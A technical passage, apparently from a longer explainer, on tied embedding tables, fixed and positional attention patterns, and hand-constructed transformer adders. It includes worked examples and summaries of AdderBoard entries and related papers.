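An embedding width of 1 is not enough to output all ten digits. If digit d is represented by the number d, its score is a multiple of d, so the highest score always goes to 9 or 0. In any number of dimensions, a token can have the uniquely highest score only if its vector is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the vectors. Points on a line give only two corners, but every point on an arc or a parabola is a corner, so a width of 2 is enough for ten digits, or for any number of digits if the arithmetic is precise enough.

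If the input vector goes directly to the output, the arc maps each digit to itself, but the parabola maps almost every digit to 9. For example, the parabola's input vector for 7 is (7, 49), which scores 2,450 for digit 7 and 4,032 for digit 9. The layers of an adder with a tied parabola must therefore remove or outweigh the input's squares before they can use the second coordinate for the constant −1.

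Formulas can also replace embedding tables in language models, although tying the input and output may then be impossible. *Kronecker Embeddings* (Shravan, 2026) computes a long vector for each token from its bytes and their positions, then projects it to the model's width with one learned matrix. The long vector and the residual stream have different widths, so the output needs its own table. In three pairs of training runs with a 124-million-parameter design, this method gave a loss 2.5% lower than a tied baseline. It doesn't reduce the parameter count at that size, because the separate output table is as large as the tied table it replaces.

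### Which of the two jobs wins

A learned embedding table used for both input and output has to compromise between the two, and in language models the result seems to suit the output better. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, one with tied tables and one with separate tables.

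Two training runs have no reason to use the same coordinates, and the raw similarity between their tables was close to zero. Lopardo and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from one table to the other, and then averaged the cosine similarity between the two vectors for each token. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

| Tables compared | OLMo-1B | GPT-Neo-2.7B (tied) and Pythia-2.8B (untied) |
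|---|---|---|
| Tied table and untied output table | 0.719 | 0.637 |
| Tied table and untied input table | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Untied input and untied output table | 0.574 | 0.518 |

In both pairs, the tied table resembled the untied input table even less than the untied output table did. The OLMo runs used different versions of the training data, which could account for some of the gap between them. That difference doesn't as easily explain why the tied table resembled one untied table so much more than the other. Press and Wolf had found the same pattern in LSTMs. They ranked word pairs by distance in each table, and the tied table's ranking correlated with the output table's at 0.65 in their small model and 0.77 in their large one, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 for the input table's.

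Press and Wolf explained this by how often each row changes. Each training step updates every output row, because every token's score enters the softmax, but it updates an input row only if that row's token occurs in the text. Lopardo and colleagues measured the imbalance by training a tied OLMo-1B from scratch and recording the gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. Over the first 1,000 steps, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared table came from the output side.

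They then tested whether this imbalance caused the bias by multiplying the gradient from the input side by five. After 10,000 steps, similarity to the untied input table had risen from 0.216 to 0.222, and similarity to the untied output table had fallen from 0.384 to 0.369. Both changes are in the predicted direction, but they are tiny for a fivefold increase, and each figure comes from a single run. The test supports the gradient explanation but doesn't show that it accounts for most of the bias. Perplexity on one test set worsened from 35.7 to 36.6, and results on other benchmarks were mixed.

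Lopardo and colleagues also argue that the bias makes the first layers less useful. They used the tuned lens, a method that learns a simple map from each layer to the model's final prediction and measures the remaining error. At the input, the error was about 9.2 bits in the tied OLMo model and 7.0 bits in the untied one. Two other pairs of models showed larger gaps, although one pair compared a model with 4 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. A larger error shows that the early vectors are further from the final prediction, but it doesn't show that the model predicts worse, because later layers may compensate, as they acknowledge.

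This imbalance should be smaller in small adders. With only ten digits, nearly every training batch contains every token as input, so every input row gets updated. When the digits are placed on an arc, their rows aren't separate parameters. The radius and starting angle affect all ten digits as both input and output, and the step affects every digit except 0.

### Which language models tie

Whether developers tie the two tables depends largely on model size. According to Lopardo and colleagues, Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie their tables, and those with 8 billion or more don't. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 keep separate tables. Shravan lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as small to medium-sized families that tie them. Older models often tied their tables too, including BERT, the GPT-2 family and, according to *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), OPT.

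The savings explain most of this pattern. Tying would remove 25.8 million of the 70.4 million parameters in Pythia-70M, or 37%, but less than 5% of those in Pythia-2.8B. Tying also appears to reduce performance only slightly. Lopardo and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chung and colleagues in which untying raised a multilingual model's average benchmark score from 62.3 to 62.7 but added 92 million parameters during pre-training. A second table of 20 parameters would make a 57-parameter adder about 35% larger.

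### Reading a shared table

Interpretability researchers often treat a direction in the residual stream as a feature, meaning that it represents some property the model uses. Embedding tables seem a good place to look for features because each row belongs to a known token. In an untied model, the input row shows how the network represents a token it has read, and the output row shows which direction raises that token's score. A tied row does both, so its position is harder to interpret. Two words may have similar vectors because they mean similar things in the input or because they are plausible in the same places in the output. The results of Lopardo and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the second explanation, at least in language models.

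However, untying doesn't make the input rows easy to interpret. Shravan looked up the nearest neighbours of words such as "run" in six language models, some tied and some not. The neighbours were mostly the same word with a capital letter, a leading space or a leading punctuation mark. Related words such as "running" and "ran" were not consistently among the closest.

Tying also doesn't guarantee that the output table will decode an input vector correctly, because that depends on the table's geometry. The logit lens applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer and picks the highest-scoring token. With the parabola above, it would decode the input vector for 7 as 9, even though both tables are the same. With the arc, it would correctly decode it as 7.

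Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Weight Tying* that a matrix's transpose is not generally its inverse. They call a pair of tables consistent when W_U W_E is the identity matrix, which ordinary tying doesn't ensure. Their alternative uses ZT⁻¹ for the input and TZᵀ for the output, where Z is a shared table with perpendicular columns of length 1 and T is a learned matrix. On models with 256 million to 1.3 billion parameters, this made further training of existing models more stable, but results were mixed for models trained from scratch.

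Even with this kind of consistency, T cancels when an input vector goes directly to the output, so the score between two tokens is still the dot product of two rows of Z. The score is still symmetric, and ABAB is still impossible without a layer in between. This consistency also doesn't ensure that each token decodes as itself. For example, if the columns of the parabolic table are made perpendicular and of length 1, the vector for 7 still decodes as 9.

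In Zarechnev's adder, the output uses a projection as well as the shared table. The residual stream has five numbers per position, and the 2 × 5 matrix counted earlier, here called P, reduces the final vector h to two numbers before the comparison with the arc. The score of digit d is (Ph) · e_d, which equals h · (Pᵀe_d). An input 7 enters the stream as e_7 in the first two coordinates, but the direction that raises the score of an answer 7 is Pᵀe_7. Anyone looking for the answer in the stream therefore has to use Pᵀe_7, even though the parameter count lists only one digit table.

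## Fixing where attention looks

Fixed routing suits addition because a column's digits are always in the same places. However, people use "fixed attention" for three different designs, and only two of them settle in advance where the head looks:

- A constant pattern replaces the attention weights with a table or a formula. The head has no queries or keys and keeps only the value and output matrices.
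- A position-only head computes its queries and keys from the part of the residual vector that encodes position. The tokens have no effect on its pattern, so anyone could calculate the pattern once and use it as a constant.
- A head with frozen random weights has ordinary query and key matrices, filled with random numbers that training never changes. The vectors entering those matrices still depend on the tokens, so the pattern does too.

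In an ordinary head, W_Q and W_K together have 2dh weights, where d is the model width and h is the head size. The last column of this table uses the 360-parameter model counted earlier, in which d and h are both 4.

| Design | Does the pattern change with the tokens? | Query and key weights left to train | Trained weights saved per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | Yes | 2dh | 0 |
| Position-only head reading p coordinates | No | 2ph | 16 of 32, if p = 2 |
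| Constant pattern | No | 0 | 32 of 32 |
| Frozen random weights | Yes | 0 | 32 of 32 |

A constant attention pattern would save 65,536 weights per head in the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, where d is 512 and h is 64.

Under Paradigm's counting rule, freezing random weights would not reduce the parameter count, and a constant attention pattern could increase it if the model stored the pattern as a table. With 34 positions and a causal mask, the table would have up to 595 non-zero entries and replace only 32 weights. Small adders avoid storing the table by generating the pattern from a short formula.

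### A wave that repeats every 11 positions

Suppose the input is `a0…a9 + b0…b9 =`, with the ones digit of each number first. Digit a_i is at position i, the plus sign is at position 10, digit b_i is at position 11 + i, and the equals sign is at position 21.

The model predicts the first answer digit, s_0, from the equals sign at position 21. It predicts each later digit from the position of the one before, so it predicts s_i from position 21 + i. From there, a_i is always 21 positions back and b_i is always 10 positions back. These distances differ by 11, so a score that repeats every 11 positions is the same for both digits:

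score = λ cos(2π(distance − 10) / 11)

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at distances 10 and 21. The next peak would be at distance 32, which is before the start of the sequence. The softmax therefore gives a_i and b_i almost exactly half the weight each, and the head outputs the average of their value vectors.

A position-only head can produce this score with two coordinates. Position t gets the point (cos 2πt/11, sin 2πt/11) on a circle of radius 1. The key is this point, and the query is the point for its own position, rotated back by ten steps and multiplied by λ, which includes the usual division by the square root of the head size. The dot product of two points on this circle is the cosine of the angle between them, which gives the formula above, so the head needs only a scale and an angle.

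Softmax weights never reach zero, so some weight leaks to the wrong positions. The nearest wrong positions are one step away from a peak, where the cosine is cos(2π/11) ≈ 0.841. At a scale of 100, their scores are lower by 100 × (1 − 0.841) ≈ 15.9, so each gets about e^−15.9 times the weight of a right position, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. There are at most four such neighbours, and positions further away get far less. If the plus and equals signs count as 0, the worst possible error in the sum of the two digits is as follows:

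| Scale λ | Weight of a nearest wrong position, relative to a right one | Largest error in the digit sum |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.014 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 0.00007 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.00000013 | 0.000005 |

A scale of 27 would be just enough for an output step that rounds to the nearest digit, although the carry may need more accuracy. At 100, the leakage is about as small as the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic, so a larger scale would help little.

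The same wave can also locate the digits needed for the carry. With an offset of 0 instead of 10, it peaks at distances 0, 11 and 22. From position 21 + i, those peaks fall on the previous answer digit s_(i−1) and the previous pair, b_(i−1) and a_(i−1), and each digit gets a third of the attention weight. The network can then compute the carry from the output of a head with this offset. The five-parameter adder that Ganesan reports has one head with each offset, both with a scale of 60.

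This layout also handles both ends of the sum. For s_0, the carry head attends only to the equals and plus signs, so if both count as 0, there is no incoming carry. For the eleventh answer digit, s_10, the offset of 10 points to the same two signs. The model then adds 0 and 0, so the answer digit is the carry from the tenth column.

Adding numbers with n digits requires a period of n + 1. A longer wave has a flatter peak, so the scale must grow roughly with the square of n to keep leakage the same. For hundred-digit numbers, the scale would need to be about 8,200.

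*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024), by Zhong and Andreas, describes another hand-built adder that routes digits with cosines of their positions. It uses a slower wave, the cosine of (k − i)/n for places k and i in an n-digit number. The angle changes by less than one radian across the whole number, so the wave can single out one digit but doesn't repeat to pick out its partner as well. For ten-digit numbers, the gap between neighbouring scores is about 0.005 times the scale, so matching the leakage above would take a scale of about 3,200.

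### Early evidence from translation

Researchers tried fixed attention patterns in translation models long before anyone competed to build small adders. In *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) started from the observation that many trained heads simply attend to a neighbouring word. In every layer of the encoder, the part of the model that reads the source sentence, they replaced seven of the eight heads with constant patterns. Three put all their weight on the current, previous or next token. The other four spread it over the text to the left, the text to the right, or the whole sentence with more weight towards its start or its end.

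They also tried fixing all eight heads. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations, for models with six encoder and six decoder layers.

| Translation | Training sentences | Eight learned heads | Seven fixed, one learned | Eight fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 |
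| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 |

Fixed patterns helped when training data was scarce, probably because the model did not have to learn from few examples that neighbouring words matter. With more data, they made little difference. Fixing all eight heads reduced the English–German model from 91.7 to 88.5 million parameters. This agrees with the formula above, which gives a reduction of 3.1 million for 48 heads at 65,536 weights each.

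The meaning of an ambiguous word often depends on a distant clue. Raganato and colleagues tested how well a trained model with seven fixed heads and one learned head could choose the right meaning. It was right 83.4% of the time, and 81.6% with the learned head disabled. The drop was larger in a model with only one decoder layer, from 79.3% to 76.1%. Even the models with eight fixed encoder heads had learned attention in the decoder, which could choose source words by their content, so the experiments don't show that a translation model can work with fixed patterns alone.

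### Random weights and random patterns

Freezing the query and key weights has very different effects from freezing the attention pattern. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) compares the two in models based on Llama, Meta's family of open language models. The Frozen-QK model keeps its random query and key matrices fixed, while everything else trains as usual. The MixiT model gives each head a fixed random attention pattern that doesn't depend on the tokens.

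Some of the tasks require an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada", an induction head raises the score of "Lovelace". This usually takes two layers. A head in the first layer writes the identity of the previous token into each position, and a head in the second layer attends to the position whose previous token matches the current one.

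In the retrieval task, the model reads up to 30 key–value pairs and then a key, and must produce the matching value. The k-hop task repeats the induction step several times, using each answer as the next token to look up. The table reports accuracy for the first five tasks (higher is better) and log perplexity for the last two (lower is better).

| Task | Fully trained | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
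| Retrieval | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| k-hop induction | 99.99% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Ten-digit addition | 98.58% | 100% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 95.80% | 97.38% | 96.17% |
| Review sentiment | 90.55% | 90.86% | 92.56% |
| Wikitext-103, log perplexity | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| FineWeb-Edu, log perplexity | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Dong and colleagues found an induction head in Frozen-QK, which almost matches the fully trained model on retrieval. The random matrices stay fixed during training, but the embeddings and other layers can learn to put the relevant information in directions that those matrices happen to compare.

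MixiT can't do this because its attention pattern doesn't depend on what the vectors contain. Its retrieval score is no better than guessing. A model that picked one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time if the number of pairs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30.

On language modelling, Frozen-QK looks closer to full training on a log scale than it does in raw perplexity. Assuming natural logarithms, its perplexity is about 12% higher than the fully trained model's on FineWeb-Edu and 34% higher on Wikitext-103, while MixiT's is about 2.8 and 2.6 times as high. Random query and key weights thus give most of the benefit of content-based attention, while random constant patterns lose much more of it.

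The addition results fit the earlier argument that a column's digits are always in known places. Arbitrary constant patterns can also work, but they need many heads, while a designer who picks the patterns deliberately needs only two. MixiT's 100% came from the best settings that Dong and colleagues found. With 16 heads and a width of 512, it got only 34.7% of sums right. They suggest that extra heads help because each has a different random pattern, which gives the MLP more mixtures to use.

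### Fixing a quarter of a language model's heads

Language models need some content-based attention, but not necessarily in every head. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads normally for half of its training. They then ran it on 32 sequences of 4,096 tokens and measured how much each head's attention pattern varied between sequences. For the 25% of heads that varied least, they replaced each head's pattern with its average across the sequences. They continued training the rest of the model, including those heads' value and output matrices.

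A table of averages would have millions of entries per head, so they fitted a simpler formula to it. The weight that position i gives to position j is proportional to

exp(α(j) + ρ(i − j))

where α depends on the earlier position and ρ on the distance. They skipped any head that this formula fitted badly. The two functions take 8,192 stored numbers per head and replace 98,304 query and key weights. The period-11 pattern is a special case of the same formula, in which α is zero and ρ is a cosine wave.

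Fixing 25% of the attention heads raised perplexity by an average of 0.77% over three training runs, and fixing 50% raised it by 2.5%. In a single run of a model with about a billion parameters, fixing 25% raised perplexity by 0.51%. The model needs time to adapt after the heads are fixed. Fixing them at the very end of training, with no further updates, raised perplexity by 8.2%.

Li and colleagues also ran controls to test whether the choice of heads mattered and whether the fixed patterns did anything useful. The controls used a separate set of three runs of the smaller model, so the figure for fixing the least variable heads differs slightly from the one above.

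| Treatment of 25% of the heads | Rise in perplexity, same training text | Rise in perplexity, same training time |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the least variable heads | 0.66% | 0.46% |
| Fix random heads, same number in each layer | 1.28% | 1.24% |
| Delete the least variable heads | 0.81% | 0.11% |

Choosing heads at random nearly doubled the increase in perplexity on the same text, so the choice of heads matters. The fixed patterns contributed less, since deleting the same heads raised perplexity by only 0.14 percentage points more than fixing them. With equal training time, deletion did better because a model with fewer heads processes more text in that time.

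Deletion did even better with a selection method designed for it, which uses gradients to estimate how much the loss depends on each head. Li and colleagues tested this on the smaller model after a longer period of ordinary training. On the same text, deleting heads chosen this way raised perplexity by about 1.3%, while fixing the least variable heads raised it by 1.6%. With equal time, the increases were about 1.1% and 1.5%. In the billion-parameter run, fixing did slightly better, raising perplexity by 0.51% compared with 0.67% for deletion.

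The penalties seem to be small largely because the model could nearly do without these heads, so the results don't show that fixed patterns can replace ordinary attention. The chosen heads also differ from those in an adder. They spread their attention widely, with only 19% on the latest 64 tokens, whereas an adder's head puts nearly all its weight on two or three positions.

One result does suggest that the fixed heads are useful. Li and colleagues trained several models further on a recall task with eight key–value pairs, then tested them with 64. The model with fixed heads answered 54% of queries correctly, compared with 26% for ordinary attention and 27% to 29% for the two models with deleted heads. The cause of the improvement is unclear. Three quarters of the model's heads still used content, so the fixed heads weren't finding the right pairs on their own. On longer inputs that still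 had eight pairs, the models with deleted heads did slightly better.

### When the right position depends on the input

Leaving out the leading zeros breaks the period-11 adder. In the padded format, b_0 is always at position 11. In 7+5=, it is at position 2, and in 21+543= (12 + 345 with the lowest digits first), it is at position 3. Without padding, the position of b_0 depends on where the plus sign is, and a fixed attention pattern can't adjust to that. Padding therefore removes some of the need for content-based attention.

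A fixed attention pattern can sometimes handle a source token whose position varies by collecting information from every position it could occupy. In the last-even-number task, for example, the right answer after 5 3 8 7 + is 8. The six even numbers from 0 to 10 can be given the codes 1 to 6, and every other token the code 0, with an attention weight that falls tenfold with each step back. The 8 has code 5 and is two steps before the plus sign, so the head outputs a number proportional to 0.05. If the sequence starts with a 6 instead of a 5, the number becomes 0.0504. The first non-zero digit always identifies the latest even number.

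This works without any queries or keys, but the MLP must map 0.05, 0.0504 and 0.005 to the same answer, and it needs more hidden units as the possible distance grows. By contrast, an ordinary head can put nearly all its weight on the latest even number, wherever it is.

The resources a fixed attention pattern needs grow much faster when the task is to look up one item among many. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) studied a task in which the input lists 2^m keys, each m bits long and paired with a one-bit value. The last token is one of the keys, and the model must output its value. They proved that a single ordinary attention head can do this in a model of width m + 2, because the query matches one key better than all the others.

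They then considered uniform attention, the constant pattern that gives every earlier position the same weight. Whatever the query is, the heads deliver the same summary of the list. The summary must therefore contain all 2^m values, since any of them might be the answer. If the model stores each number in p bits, one number in the summary can distinguish at most 2^(p+m) cases. A model with D layers therefore needs a width of at least

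2^m / (D(p + m))

With m = 20, four layers and 16-bit numbers, this comes to about 7,300, while an ordinary head needs a width of only 22. Altabaa and colleagues proved the bound for uniform attention, but similar reasoning applies to any constant pattern if its heads output numbers with limited precision. The width limits how much information a position can receive, so a wider model can bring along more items that it might need. Addition needs only the sum of two digits and a carry, so a very narrow model is enough.

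Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on the task, for values of m from 2 to 6. The models with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy in every run, even at width m + 2. With uniform attention, accuracy fell to about 55% at m = 6, where guessing gives 50%, even in a model with four layers and a width of 256. The bound doesn't explain that failure, because a width of 256 leaves room for a separate number for each of the 64 keys. The model probably could have represented a solution but failed to learn it, which Altabaa and colleagues also suggest as a possibility.

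### Knowing the route in advance

Fixed routing tells an analyst which positions can affect which others before the model receives any input. In a one-layer adder with the two heads described above, answer digit s_i depends on five earlier digits at most:

| Head | Positions it reads from 21 + i | Digits it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Offset 10 | i and 11 + i | a_i and b_i |
| Offset 0 | i − 1, 10 + i and 21 + i | a_(i−1), b_(i−1) and s_(i−1) |

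Any explanation of s_3 that involves a_7 must be wrong, apart from the effect of leakage. Five digits also have few enough combinations that someone can check them all.

An ordinary head doesn't allow this, because its pattern has to be measured separately for each input. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) shows how much of the pattern can be found without measuring it. It approximates each key as a position part plus a content part, which splits the attention weight into a positional term multiplied by a content term. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the positional terms either favour nearby tokens, decay slowly with distance or are nearly uniform. The positional term still depends on the current token, though, and the content term changes with the text. In a head with fixed routing, the content term is constant, so the positional term alone determines the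 pattern.

Constant patterns also let us combine several layers in advance. If A₁ and A₂ are the patterns of one head in the first layer and one in the second, the product A₂A₁ gives the weight of every two-step route between positions. Elhage and colleagues describe a similar thought experiment with recorded patterns, but constant patterns are known without running the model. The product is more helpful when the patterns are selective. Two heads that each read two positions leave few routes to examine, while the diffuse patterns in Li and colleagues' language model connect almost every position to all the earlier ones.

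Dong and colleagues' Frozen-QK model, whose query and key weights are random and frozen, has fewer trained parameters than a standard transformer, but an analyst still has to run it on each input to find out where its heads attend.

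## Setting the weights of an adding circuit by hand

Once a designer has decided which positions each head reads, the remaining job is to choose the numbers that turn the digits found there into an answer. This takes no data and no training. Designers of constructed adders typically do four things, in roughly this order:

1. Choose an algorithm that a person could carry out on paper.
2. Give each variable in the algorithm its own place in the residual stream.
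3. Use attention for steps that move a value between positions, and the MLP for steps that depend on a threshold.
4. Find weights that are equal, or could be made equal, and store each value once.

The blog post *pen is mightier than the gpu* (2026) works through most of this for two-digit numbers, using two attention layers and no MLP. The sum 17 + 25 enters as the digits 1, 7, 2, 5 and an end token. Each position has a vector of three numbers: an empty place for the units sum, the digit, and a marker that is −1 for units digits and +1 for tens digits and the end token.

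In the first layer, the query is the marker times 10 and the key is the marker times −10. For the end token's query, the units digits score 100 and everything else scores −100, so attention splits evenly between 7 and 5. The value matrix doubles their average, 6, and puts 12 in the empty place. The second layer flips the sign of the key, so the end token attends to the tens digits and to itself, since they all have the same marker. Each of these three tokens gets a third of the attention, so the value matrix must multiply by 3 instead of 2. The end token finishes with the vector (12, 3, 1), which contains both column sums and the leftover marker.

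The network doesn't compute the carry. Ordinary Python code checks whether 12 is at least 10, carries the 1 and prints 42. AdderBoard's rules wouldn't allow code outside the network to do this. Heads with fixed attention patterns can only produce weighted sums of the digits, so the network would need an MLP to compute the carry, however well the attention weights were chosen.

### Recovering the carry from the digit just written

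A complete design for adding ten-digit numbers can use the period-11 layout described earlier, with the lowest digit first. If the delimiters are written as 0, the vocabulary needs only the ten digits, and the input is a_0…a_9, 0, b_0…b_9, 0. The algorithm is the addition method taught in school, which adds the numbers digit by digit and carries when a sum reaches 10.

As noted earlier, the model can work out each carry from the previous column's digits and the answer digit it wrote there. Let p be the sum of the two input digits in the previous column, z the answer digit written there, c′ the carry that came into that column, and c the carry that goes out of it. The school method says that

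p + c′ = 10c + z

which rearranges to

p − z = 10c − c′

Since c and c′ are each 0 or 1, there are only four possible values:

| Carry into the previous column, c′ | Carry out of it, c | p − z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |

Without a carry out, p − z is 0 or −1, and with one it is 9 or 10, so a single threshold anywhere between 0 and 9 recovers the carry. The threshold test doesn't need c′ as a separate input, because z already depends on it.

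The next step is to give each quantity a place in the residual stream. Let t be the sum of the two digits in the current column. A width of 6 is enough:

| Place | At the start | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The token's digit | Unchanged |
| 2 and 3 | The position, as a point on a circle with period 11 | Unchanged |
| 4 | The constant 1 | Unchanged |
| 5 | 0 | The sum head adds t, and the MLP turns it into the answer digit |
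| 6 | 0 | The carry head adds p + z |

The sum head reads a_i and b_i. It gets their average and doubles it to give t. The carry head reads the two digits of the previous column and z. It averages all three and multiplies by 3, which gives p + z instead of p − z. But z is the current token, so it is still in place 1, and subtracting it twice gives the right quantity, which we can call u:

u = (p + z) − 2z = p − z

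The MLP then applies two thresholds. A pair of ReLU units makes a ramp that is flat, rises, and is flat again, and the ramp works as a threshold if no input ever falls on the slope. For the carry, it can rise between 0 and 9:

carry = (ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 9)) / 9

This gives 0 when u is −1 or 0, and 1 when u is 9 or 10.

The other threshold decides whether to subtract ten from t + c. This looks like a problem, because the MLP has only one layer of ReLU units, so the decision can't wait for the carry to come out of the first pair. But u/9 is already close to the carry. Its four possible values are −0.11, 0, 1 and 1.11, so t + u/9 can stand in for t + c. Multiplying by 9 gives v = 9t + u, a whole number that is at most 82 when t + c is 9 or less, and at least 89 when t + c is 10 or more. This leaves room for another ramp:

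overflow = (ReLU(v − 82) − ReLU(v − 89)) / 7

The MLP adds carry − 10 × overflow to place 5, which already contains t. Place 5 then contains the answer digit, and the parabolic read-out selects it. Subtracting ten once is always enough, because two digits and a carry add up to at most 19.

The steep ramp for overflow magnifies small errors. If attention leaks to the wrong positions and shifts t slightly, the error in the answer can be more than ten times as large as that shift. With an attention scale of 60, the worst-case error is about 0.05, well below the 0.5 that the read-out can tolerate. A scale of 27 would be just enough for the read-out alone, but this circuit would fail at that scale.

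### Adding 57 and 68

With two-digit numbers, the period is 3 instead of 11. The sum 57 + 68 becomes 7 5 0 8 6 0 when each number is written lowest digit first and followed by a 0. The table shows how the model writes the answer.

| Digit being written | Current column, t | Previous column, p | Previous answer digit, z | p − z | Carry | t + carry | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 8 = 15 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 |
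| Tens | 5 + 6 = 11 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Hundreds | 0 + 0 = 0 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the units digit, the carry head finds only delimiters, so there is no carry. The model subtracts ten from 15 and writes 5.

That 5 becomes the current token. The carry head now attends to 7, 8 and 5, so p − z is 10, and the model adds 1 to the 11 in the tens column. It subtracts 10 from 12 and writes 2. For the hundreds digit, p − z is 9 because the tens column had itself received a carry, but the threshold produces a carry of 1 for either value. The sum head now attends to the delimiters, so the hundreds digit is just the carry. The model has written 5, 2, 1, which is 125 with the lowest digit first.

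### Merging equal weights

This design is easy to follow but wasteful. Its MLP has four hidden units and a width of 6, so its two matrices have 48 entries. Only 17 are non-zero, and ignoring signs, they take seven distinct values: 1, 2, 9, 82, 89, 1/9 and 10/7. The sum head's gain of 2 is already among these. The attention scale, the angle that aims the sum head and the carry head's gain of 3 bring the total to ten, provided that formulas generate the embedding and output tables.

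Several AdderBoard entries went through a similar reduction. The contestant cosminscn submitted a 130-parameter adder that also used one layer, two heads, a period-11 encoding, ReLU units to detect the carry and a parabolic read-out. It already stored its matrices in rank-1 form, as one column multiplied by one row, which takes 8 numbers for a 4 × 4 matrix instead of 16.

According to Papailiopoulos's summaries of the entries, cosminscn's next version had 66 parameters. Two rotation angles replaced the query matrices, presumably one for each head's offset. The matrix that writes the heads' results into the residual stream was reduced to two non-zero numbers, enough for one gain per head. Another contestant, lichengliu03, built an adder of the same width with 50 parameters, partly by using the same numbers for the embedding and for the direction in which attention reads the digit.

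Merging weights is easier when one of them can take a range of values. The carry threshold can be anywhere between 0 and 9, so a designer can pick a number that the model already uses elsewhere. By contrast, the gain that converts an average of two numbers into their sum must be 2.

### A running sum instead of a carry

Litzenberger's 36-parameter adder has no carry. It adds the complete numbers first and then reads off the answer from the highest digit down, which avoids the problem that a carry from the last column can change the first digit. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that the running sum was the natural choice for a model with room for only one value per position.

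The circuit must multiply each digit by its place value. A head in the first layer computes the place value by attending to the delimiters, which are the start token, the plus sign and the equals sign. Its ALiBi slope of log 10 makes the weight on a delimiter fall tenfold with each step away, just as place values fall from left to right. The padded format puts the delimiters 11 positions apart, so when a new number begins, the previous delimiter's weight is 10¹¹ times smaller than the new one's, and the place values effectively start again.

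The model's MLP is gated, so it can multiply each digit by its place value. The second layer then attends equally to every position, which adds up the products. The place values after the equals sign are negative, so each answer digit the model writes reduces the total, which is always the part of the answer still to be written.

To choose a digit, the model compares this remainder with each candidate digit plus a half, multiplied by the current place value, and picks the candidate with the smallest error. For 57 + 68, the remainder starts at 125:

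| Place value | Remainder | Closest candidates | Errors | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 50 and 150 | 75 and 25 | 1 |
| 10 | 25 | 15, 25 and 35 | 10, 0 and 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 4.5 and 5.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 5, after rounding up |

Adding a half makes choosing the digit with the smallest error equivalent to finding the largest digit that fits into the remainder. This fails in the last column, where the remainder is a whole number and two candidates always tie, so Litzenberger has to round that digit up. Two ReLU units compute the size of each error, one for positive errors and one for negative ones. The negative of that size is the digit's score, so the model doesn't need a separate output table.

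An ordinary attention head produces averages, not sums, so the running total comes out divided by the number of positions. Litzenberger scales the candidate digits down by the same factor, which leaves the result of the comparison unchanged. The factor comes from another head that gives equal weight to every position. Its value is 1 at the start token and 0 elsewhere, so it outputs one divided by the number of positions, and the candidate digits are multiplied by this output.

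The other obstacle is that softmax weights always sum to one. If a head attends only to the start token, that token gets all the weight however large the distance penalty is, and nothing decays. Litzenberger therefore uses a variant called softmax1, which adds 1 to the denominator:

weight of token i = exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ_j exp(x_j))

A single token with score x now gets the weight exp(x) / (1 + exp(x)), which can shrink towards zero, but does so exponentially only if exp(x) is much smaller than 1. Starting from a score of 0, the first step would reduce the weight from 0.5 to about 0.091, a factor of 5.5 instead of 10. Litzenberger subtracts 30 from the scores, so that each step reduces the weight by a factor of ten to within about one part in 10¹³. The sum has 11 digits, so a larger error in the highest place values would make the lowest digits wrong.

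Litzenberger also wanted people who opened the file to recognise the result as a plausible transformer. An earlier idea was to get the powers of ten from rotary encoding by applying small rotations to the values. Litzenberger dropped it because models normally rotate only queries and keys.

The running sum needs much more numerical precision than the column-by-column design. In the worked example, no value in the residual stream is larger than 27, the largest sum of three digits. Litzenberger's adder already needs 64-bit numbers for its 11-digit total. For hundred-digit numbers, the total would have up to 101 digits, and no standard number format is precise enough. The column-by-column design would need only a longer period and a larger attention scale for numbers that long.

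### From 36 parameters to 10

Most later record holders used columns instead of running sums. The table lists the constructed AdderBoard entries from 36 parameters down to 10, the lowest count on the board in April 2026.

| Parameters | Contestant | Layers | Width | Heads | Main savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Litzenberger | 2 | 5 | 5, then 1 | ALiBi supplies the place values |
| 33 | fblissjr | 1 | 3 | 3 | Running sum used only for the carry; parabolic read-out |
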